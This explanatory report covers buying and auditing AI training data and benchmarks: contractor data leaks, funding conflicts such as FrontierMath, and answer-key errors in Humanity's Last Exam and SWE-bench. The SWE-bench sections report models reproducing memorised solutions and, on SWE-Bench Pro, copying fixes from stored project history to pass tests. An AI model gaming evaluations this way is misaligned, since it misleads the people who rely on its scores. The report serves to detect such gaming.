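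Tracking software probably deters some cheating, but workers can get around it with a second computer or a phone. It also suits legal work badly, since a lawyer may read a lease for 20 minutes without typing anything. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's report, read instructions with the tracker off to appear faster, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. If many people do this, the records understate how long tasks take, and the vendor plans the next order as if a four-hour task took three.

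Xu and Malkin recommend screen recording only as a last resort. For most orders, the buyer can learn more from a form that saves successive drafts and pasted text, with the workers' knowledge, and records nothing else on the computer. Screen recording makes more sense for a small held-out set, where one copied answer does more harm, but someone still has to watch the recordings. At eight times normal speed, a three-hour recording takes about 22 minutes to watch, which costs $38 at the lawyer's rate. It's cheaper to watch only the sessions that other evidence has called into question.

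## Leaks, resale and conflicts of interest

The order can be a waste of money even if all 2,000 lease items are correct, because a competitor may have a copy or a model may have already trained on the questions meant to test it. Inspecting the items won't reveal either problem, so the buyer has to find out how the vendor stores its files, who else the vendor works for, and who paid for the test.

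### Client files that anyone could open

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's summary of the investigation, the journalists reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals on the weaknesses of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as its difficulty with complex questions. Scale AI had tried to hide the client's identity but left Google's branding in some files. Other documents described at least ten xAI projects, one of which had 700 prompts for improving conversation. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "low quality".

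Outsiders could also edit some of the files. There are no reports that anyone did, but changing one line of the guidelines could have caused errors in the work of every contractor who followed them.

A week earlier, Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, had assured Scale AI's clients that the company kept each client's data isolated and met the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security standards. A company can hold such certificates and still have a project manager who shares files through an open link to get new contractors started quickly. A buyer can check for this in minutes by opening the project's links in a browser that isn't logged in. Scale AI responded by disabling all public sharing, which is safer than reminding people to be careful.

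### The breach at Mercor

The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models from many developers. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the tool. The code searched for database passwords and cloud account keys, then sent them to the attackers, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

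Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The malicious code was gone from LiteLLM within hours of its discovery, but a stolen key works until its owner changes it, which may be how the intruder kept access for days.

The two sides describe the loss very differently. Lapsus$, an extortion gang with a reason to exaggerate, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Mercor (2026), which has a reason to play the damage down, announced after its investigation that the intruder had obtained sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of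 its nearly five million experts. It gave no number, and even 1% would be almost 50,000 people. Mercor also called the impact on client information very limited, but did not say whether the stolen files included test questions, which anyone with a private benchmark at Mercor would need to know.

A Meta spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026) that Meta had paused its work with Mercor (*USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI didn't respond. In June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. If Mercor counts Meta as a frontier lab, that would suggest Meta had returned, but Mercor didn't name any clients.

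Mercor attributes the limited damage to many clients having contractors work on the clients' own platforms. This arrangement is sensible for any buyer that can build a platform, because the vendor then stores fewer of the buyer's items. But contractors have filed at least seven class actions, which allege among other things that the breach exposed screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If a vendor's tracking software takes screenshots while a contractor works on the buyer's platform, the vendor still gets pictures of the buyer's items. The buyer should ask whether the software does this and how soon the vendor deletes the pictures.

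### What a competitor or a model gains from a leak

A competitor that obtained the guidelines for the lease order would learn that the buyer's model overlooks limits on what a landlord must pay, and that the buyer probably wants to serve small businesses. It would also get worked examples that took several pilots to develop. It wouldn't learn whether the new data fixed the problem, and the information would go out of date as the model improved.

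A leaked training item is still useful to the buyer, though it no longer gives them an advantage, but a leaked test item may be worthless. If 40 questions from a 400-question test leak, a model that would otherwise score 50% can score 55%, which may be enough to change which model comes first.

Leaked rubrics can do harm even if the questions don't leak. If a model trains on many rubrics for lease questions that reward mentioning written notice, it may learn to mention written notice in every reply, including when the lease doesn't require it.

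### When a competitor buys part of the vendor

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own AI. The stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Scale AI's other clients worried mainly about what Meta might learn, because they often gave Scale AI proprietary data and prototype products. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, cites five people who said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities.

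Google spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024, 17% of the vendor's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was planning to stop working with Scale. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back, according to the same report.

Lennon and Levinson promised that Meta would get no access to Scale AI's internal systems or to clients' confidential information. Wang would stay on the board but step aside when a conflict arose. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told Bloomberg that Meta had no preferential access (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). These rules are reasonable, but clients can't easily check that people follow them. Wang had also run the company until that month, so he presumably already knew much about what its clients were ordering.

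None of these reports contains evidence that Meta received a competitor's data. The clients' departure shows that they took the risk seriously, though the deal wasn't their only reason for leaving. In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already been winding down its work with Scale AI because it needed more specialised data. Google had been looking for other vendors for over a year. The chief executives who praised neutrality most ran competing vendors, one of which said demand for its services had "tripled overnight".

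An independent vendor can also pass information between competitors. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a project manager who worked on projects for all three would know a lot about what each company's models do badly. A buyer can ask for staff who don't work on competitors' projects. It can also reserve the right to end the contract if the vendor's ownership changes, and require the vendor to delete the buyer's guidelines and items when the contract ends.

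### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A conflict of interest can also arise when a developer pays for a benchmark. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark.

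Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the agreement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

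In its reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Such an agreement should be in writing and cover more than training, because a developer can gain from a test without training on it. For example, it can release whichever version of its model scores best, or buy data on the topics where the model fails.

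Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even this test wouldn't be independent, because OpenAI would own and see the 50 questions, though not the solutions. The objection has merit, because a developer could pay mathematicians to solve the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Assuming an average of 15 hours per problem at $150 an hour, 50 solutions would cost about $112,000, which is very little for a large developer. There is no evidence that OpenAI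 did this.

Epoch AI went further with Tier 4, a later and harder set, and withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of its 48 private problems. Most other developers have only 12 public samples from the whole benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give the scores of OpenAI's models on the withheld problems and the rest.

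| Model and problem set | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is consistent with leaked solutions, but its margin of error is about 15 points. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, perhaps because those problems were easier. These results show no sign of cheating, but the sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

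A better test would compare OpenAI's models with models from developers that never had the solutions. If another company's model also scored ten points lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, that would probably mean those problems are simply harder. If it scored the same on the held-out problems as on the others, there would be more reason to suspect that access to the solutions had raised OpenAI's scores.

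Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a newer benchmark, supported by a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Nobody had solved its problems when it was released, so there were no solutions to leak. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check answers, but commits to offering it to everyone on the same terms. A developer that buys access could still look for loopholes in a verifier. Few subjects allow this approach, because a program must be able to recognise a correct answer that nobody knows yet.

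### Vendors that also publish benchmarks

Mercor sells training data for professional work and publishes the APEX benchmarks in the same field. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test prompts. This finding is useful, but it also helps Mercor sell tests for the other 715 occupations.

There is a good case for letting vendors build benchmarks. They already employ lawyers and bankers who can write realistic tasks, and few universities could pay for a pool of 137 experts. A vendor also risks its reputation if outsiders find wrong answers in a benchmark with its name on it. Mercor had 96 APEX-Agents tasks re-solved blind, a more thorough check than many benchmarks get.

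Low scores on a vendor's benchmark help the vendor sell training data, so it has a reason to test skills for which it can supply data. The people who write the test may also write training items, with the same habits and the same idea of a good rubric. A developer that buys those items may then score higher on the benchmark even if nobody leaked a question.

A buyer can still reasonably use a vendor's benchmark to find out what a model does badly, but needs tasks the vendor has never seen to judge whether that vendor's training data works.

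### Exclusive and shared datasets

Under an exclusive contract, the vendor may not sell the items to anyone else. If the lease order would cost $1.1 million on those terms and the vendor instead sells the items without exclusivity to four developers for $400,000 each, each developer saves $700,000 and the vendor takes in $1.6 million. This is often a good bargain for training data, since the items don't become less accurate when competitors use them, but a bad one for a private test, because another buyer may train on it.

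Exclusivity is hard to enforce because contractors remember what they wrote. For example, a lawyer might write a test item for one developer about a roof repair with a $20,000 limit, then a training item for another developer about a boiler repair with a $15,000 limit. Nobody would have resold a file, but the second developer's model would be trained on a close variant of the first developer's test item. The contract should therefore prohibit close variants as well as copies, and define what counts as a close variant. For the lease order, it could be any item that needs the same reasoning about the same kind of clause, whatever the names and amounts.

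The vendor also needs the right to sell its data. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Mercor has been trying to buy code, Slack messages, emails and recorded video meetings from start-ups that closed or were sold, for up to several hundred thousand dollars. Such records show how people work, but they may contain documents that belong to the start-ups' customers. The class actions against Mercor include an allegation that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. A buyer should ask for a list of sources and a written guarantee of ownership. It should also ask who else has bought the records, because a task built from them is a poor test of a model that has already trained on them.

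A buyer may also hear that a vendor sells the questions of a well-known benchmark. An anonymous claim is weak evidence, because competing vendors benefit from spreading it and a customer who bought the questions is unlikely to confirm it. The buyer can investigate by having new authors write questions to the same specification. If one model's score falls much further than the others' on the new questions, that model may have been trained on the old ones, although this wouldn't show who supplied them.

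### Keeping test questions private

Test questions can end up in training data by accident. A content creator may paste a draft question into a personal chatbot account to see whether the model fails, and the chatbot's developer may train on the conversation. A buyer's own staff may copy a test file into a folder of training data. Public questions are the most likely to end up in training data, and researchers have found that models memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair.

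When a model runs on its developer's systems, even careful testing exposes the questions to the developer. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the 20 held-out problems passed through OpenAI's systems. A test owner should therefore either get a written promise that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them, or run the model on computers the developer can't monitor. Developers seldom allow the second option for their best models.

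The simplest safeguard is to give people access only to the items they need. If each of the 20 lawyers can open only their own 100 items, a stolen password exposes only 5% of the order. If each person with full access has a 1% chance per year of leaking the file, reducing their number from 30 to five lowers the yearly chance of at least one leak from 26% to 5%. But some people have to see confidential material to do their work. Cox described Project Lily from leaked documents and real user prompts, which may well have come from someone with a legitimate reason to open them.

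Using separate teams for training and test data makes accidental variants less likely. Qualifying and calibrating ten more lawyers for a lease test costs about $6,000 at the earlier rate of $600 each. The two teams should work from different leases, and the test team should agree not to write training items on the subject for a set period, perhaps a year. Two lawyers can still think of the same problem independently, so someone should also compare the finished sets. A program can find shared wording, but a lawyer has to look for items that use the same reasoning in different words.

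A custodian should make that comparison. This is a named person or organisation that holds the test, records everyone who opens it and runs the models on it. The custodian shouldn't work for the vendor of the training data or for a developer whose models are tested. If a developer builds a test for its own use, it can at least appoint someone outside the team that trains the model as custodian.

The custodian can also keep some questions in reserve. Of 400 questions, it might use 300 regularly and the other 100 only before a major release. A model that does much better on the 300 than on the 100 may have seen some of the 300 before. This comparison can detect only large leaks, because the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points when the model scores around 60%. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can read the questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected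 or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

Marker strings help honest developers avoid training on a test by accident. The test's owner puts the same long, random string in every file, and developers remove any document that contains it from their training data. If a model can later complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. But the marker is lost when somebody copies only the question, rewords it or retypes it from a screenshot, so a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the test. To trace a leak, the owner can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, for instance by changing the tenant's name.

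Disclosing who paid for a test and who can read it takes little effort and would have prevented much of the dispute over FrontierMath. Readers who compare scores can then account for any advantage that access gives a company, though disclosure doesn't remove it. Contributors also need this information before they start, because a mathematician who objects to helping an AI company can't take back a problem that the company already owns.

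## Auditing a finished benchmark

Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use those scores to choose between models, so errors in the answer key mislead many people who never see the questions. An audit is a check of a benchmark already in use, preferably done by people who didn't build it. Auditors try to find out how many items are faulty and how much the faults change the scores.

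### The procedure

An auditor checking a benchmark of 400 lease questions starts by running several models on it, a few times each, and keeping every answer. If four good models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. If every model passes a question every time, the question may be easy, the models may have seen it in training, or the grader may accept almost anything.

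The models' attempts help the auditor choose which questions to check. Suppose 80 of the 400 questions are never solved by any model. The auditor checks all 80, because unsolved questions are more likely to be faulty, and also checks 80 chosen at random from the other 320.

A lawyer then re-solves the 160 questions blind, which costs $32,000 at $200 per attempt. If a task would take days, the lawyer can instead list what a correct answer must contain and compare the list with the key. The lawyer reads the models' answers last, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive.

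If the lawyer's answer differs from the key, the auditor next classifies the fault. The question may be ambiguous or lack a necessary fact, the key may be wrong, or the grader may reject good answers or accept bad ones. A grader that accepts bad answers raises scores, while the other faults usually lower them. A second lawyer judges both answers without knowing which one is from the key.

If 24 of the 80 hard questions are faulty, and 4 of the 80 others, the estimate for the whole benchmark is 24 + 4 × 4 = 40 questions, or 10%. An auditor who had checked only the hard questions could say that at least 6% of the benchmark is faulty, but not that 30% is.

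The auditor then publishes a verdict for each item, or gives the verdicts to the test's custodian if the questions are private. The owner repairs or removes the faulty items, gives the benchmark a new version number and scores the models on both versions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, without hiring contractors to write the questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the two organisations offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors submitted questions with answers and explanations, and a program put each question to several leading models. Only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. About 70,000 attempts produced roughly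 13,000 such questions, which the reviewers and organisers cut down to the final set.

The reviewers only screened what others had written, and they didn't have to verify the whole explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its findings. FutureHouse used human experts and its own research tools to compare answers with published research, and found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7%) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, chemists expect it to be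 a solid, and lists of the Earth's noble gases omit it. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmaceutical standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how disagreements are counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, their figure rises to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The remaining four points could be due to chance, the different mix of questions, or the different standard, since a conflict with the literature differs slightly from a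 disagreement between experts.

Counting reviewers' dissents does not give the true rate of wrong answers, whether the threshold is one dissent or two. If three reviewers each independently spot 70% of the wrong answers and wrongly dispute 4% of the right ones, a threshold of one dissent flags 97% of the wrong answers but also 12% of the right ones. A threshold of two flags only 78% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. It is better to treat a single dissent as a reason to investigate, and to count the question as faulty only after adjudication.

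Phan and colleagues point out that doctors often disagree about complex health topics, and that other expert-level benchmarks have similar rates of disagreement. This is a fair defence of the contributors, but it defends the questions less well. The reviewers' instructions required an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question that experts disagree on fails that requirement even if its answer key is right.

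### Why difficult benchmarks collect errors

FutureHouse blames the incentives, and simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and the models solve 80% of the other 95, the filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19. The models will hardly ever give the same wrong answer as the key, so all 5 faulty questions remain. The filter therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 5/24, or about 21%.

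If w is the share of submissions with wrong answers and s the share of sound questions that models solve, the error rate after the filter is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The rate rises as models improve. With the same 5% of wrong submissions, it is 34% when models solve 90% of the sound questions and 51% when they solve 95%. A developer who repeats a procedure from two years ago with today's models should therefore expect a worse benchmark, even if the contributors are just as careful.

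The exam's figures are consistent with this. If its 70,000 attempts had all been separate questions and 5% had wrong answers, those 3,500 would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed. This is only a rough guide, because contributors could reword a question and try again. But rewording probably made errors more common, since one of the easiest ways to make a model fail is to make the question misleading.

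In the example with 100 submissions, reviewers must catch 4 of the 5 faulty questions just to undo the filter's effect and bring the error rate back to 5%. Five minutes is seldom enough to check an answer that took a specialist hours to produce. Having another expert spend an hour on each of the final 2,500 questions would have cost $250,000 at $100 an hour, half the prize money.

### What happened when Alibaba checked every question

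Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam instead of a sample. They kept 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*).

Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation of each item separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the auditors compared the results with the answer key. Alibaba's experts then reviewed this evidence and kept an item unchanged only if they found nothing wrong with its question or answer. For the faulty items, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, which had to preserve what the question was meant to test. Models generated further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose or wrote the final version.

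More than 668 of the questions were probably sound. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The auditors also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could settle who was right. Many of the uncertain questions come from engineering and the humanities, and may be sound.

The scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. The following figures are percentages of text-only questions answered correctly.

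| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, the changed ones make up roughly 26% of the total. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. So the auditors changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes fixed notation rather than a wrong answer.

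The biology results can be roughly compared with FutureHouse's. Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the answers wrong among the biology and medicine questions that they hadn't kept unchanged. If they kept about the same share of biology questions as of the whole exam, they judged about 28% of all the biology answers wrong.

The order of the models in the table stayed the same, but the gap between first and last shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. The exam would have been only slightly misleading for picking the best of these models, but quite misleading for judging how close models were to expert knowledge.

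These results are somewhat circular because the auditors used models both to find suspicious answers and to suggest repairs. Part of the gain could come from experts accepting a plausible answer that the models happened to share. Specialists who had no part in the audit could measure how often this happened by solving a sample of 100 repaired questions blind.

At least one of the published repairs is debatable. It involves a question about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs as a sanity check. The original answer was less than 1, because the two jobs use slightly different calculations on the chip. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who ran the check might well see a figure slightly below 1, and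 that seems to be what the question's author had in mind. Adding "in theory" or "in practice" to the question would have been a clearer repair.

Zhai and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by an average of 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, when badly worded questions were repaired. Unusually low confidence might therefore help an auditor find unclear questions, although it can also mean that a question is hard.

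### SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks grade answers with tests rather than a written answer key. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a report of a problem in an open-source Python project and has to change the code to fix it. The change counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. Volunteers wrote the reports and tests for their own use, not for an exam.

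To weed out unfair tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The engineers only screened the tasks, so the tests kept whatever assumptions the volunteers who wrote them had made.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 tasks were faulty.

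The auditors found flaws in 82 tasks, 59.4% of those they examined. In 49 of them the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, in 26 they checked for something the description hadn't mentioned, and 7 had other problems. Because the auditors chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. If none of the 82 could be solved from its description, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 83.6%, so by 2026 the benchmark could measure very little further progress.

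One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Someone had filed a report asking for one of pylint's components to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The volunteer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the report. A model that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name fails, because the tests stop with an error before they check its work.

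In another case, from the mathematics library SymPy, one change fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

Three engineers missed such faults. A name like `get_annotation` looks ordinary to someone who reads the tests beside the reference solution, because both use it. The fault becomes obvious when a working solution fails, and by 2026 OpenAI had 64 attempts at each task to look through. A buyer can find such faults before release by running a few models on every task and having an engineer read some of the failures.

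### Evidence of memorised solutions

If faulty tests make a task impossible to solve from its description, a model that solves it may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites, but the description didn't ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning still mentioned the parameter and that Django had added it around version 4.1.

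Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, since programmers often choose predictable names. OpenAI therefore tested directly for memorised material. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the three had revealed. In the cases with the strongest evidence, OpenAI also confirmed that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer.

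All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem and produced the corrected line of code with its exact position in the file. GPT-5.2 produced the fix from part of a sentence about a missing username, including a condition about a missing password that wasn't in the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

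The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks. The fix deleted the comment and the lines below it, so the model only had to remember the project's old code, which was public before the fix existed. Remembering the code of a popular project is hard to avoid and isn't the same as remembering the benchmark's answers. The Gemini example is stronger because the model connected the fix to the benchmark's task number, though that number also identifies the original change on GitHub, where the project is hosted.

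OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the probes show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probes had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. Memorisation soon became a known problem on SWE-Bench Pro too. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI added a footnote about it to GPT-5.5's score in April, and that Anthropic included a similar one when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

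### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) count 1,865 tasks in all, including some from private commercial code, and describe them as human-verified. But programs again collected the tasks from the history of existing projects. Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task description to avoid the problem with hidden names.

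*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticized the benchmark the day after OpenAI's recommendation, based on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that its author carried out with Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In a task from NodeBB, which is forum software, invited users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one, so a solution that ignored the request could still pass. The tests for a task from a tool called flipt instead required a mistake by the original programmers, who had made "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". The programmers later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old tests.

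OpenAI published its own audit on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, search the project's code and read failed attempts. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

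Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a faulty task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

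The 30% is another minimum, because neither the agents nor the engineers looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 10% of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. The engineers also knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged, which gave them a reason to expect a fault. If OpenAI had mixed in 60 unflagged tasks without telling the engineers, it could have seen how often the filter missed a fault and whether the engineers ever called a task sound. With five engineers each spending an hour on each of the 60 tasks, this would have taken 300 hours and cost $30,000.

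### How well agents audit

The agents and engineers mostly found the same kinds of fault, and their labels overlapped in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over lenient tests, which the engineers gave as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task.

One would expect this if the agents relied heavily on failed attempts. An error message points directly to a test that is too strict, but a missing test produces no error, so the auditor has to notice that a requirement in the description has no check. An auditor can help an agent find missing tests by asking it to write a deliberately incomplete solution and see whether it passes.

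Agents are already useful for deciding which tasks people should review. Five one-hour reviews of every task in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro would take 3,655 hours and cost about $366,000. Reviewing only the 286 flagged tasks the same way would cost $143,000. The buyer can spend part of the difference on reviewing a random sample of the rest.

A much simpler program is enough to find some faults. The one in Ding's *What the Specification Did Not Say* (2026) lists every name, file path and exact message that a test depends on, then checks whether the description gives it or a model could infer it. On tasks set aside for checking, 89% of the dependencies the program reported were real, and it found 93% of those that existed. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on a name or path models couldn't have known. Parts of the code with such a dependency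 failed in 81% of runs, compared with 48% for similar parts without one.

Removing the affected tests changed scores on individual projects in SWE-Milestone but not the ranking. Ding also examined four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks were affected in those whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none were in those where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. This is good evidence for screening, at least against this one fault, although screening can also miss it, as it did in SWE-bench Verified.

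### Faults that raise scores

An auditor who checks only failures can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but lenient tests accepted bad solutions in 40 of the passes, and strict tests rejected good solutions in 40 of the failures. These errors cancel out, so the model's score of 80% is correct. If the auditor fixes only the strict tests, the score rises to 88%, eight points too high.

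OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation. It covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could hardly have found a lenient test among the other 362. An engineer has to read passing solutions to look for lenient tests. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If an engineer read 100 of one model's passing solutions and found that 8 didn't meet the task description, then at that rate about 47 of the 587 passes would be undeserved, and the score would fall by more than six points. At 45 minutes per solution, reading the 100 solutions would cost $7,500.

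A benchmark can produce inflated scores even when its tests are strict. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history. Tests can't detect this because the copied solution is correct. An auditor has to read the record of what the model did, and the benchmark's owner has to delete the later history from the task's files.

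Datacurve, a coding-data company, estimates on its site that SWE-Bench Pro's tests have a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 25%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 8.5% and 24%, and explains the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked.

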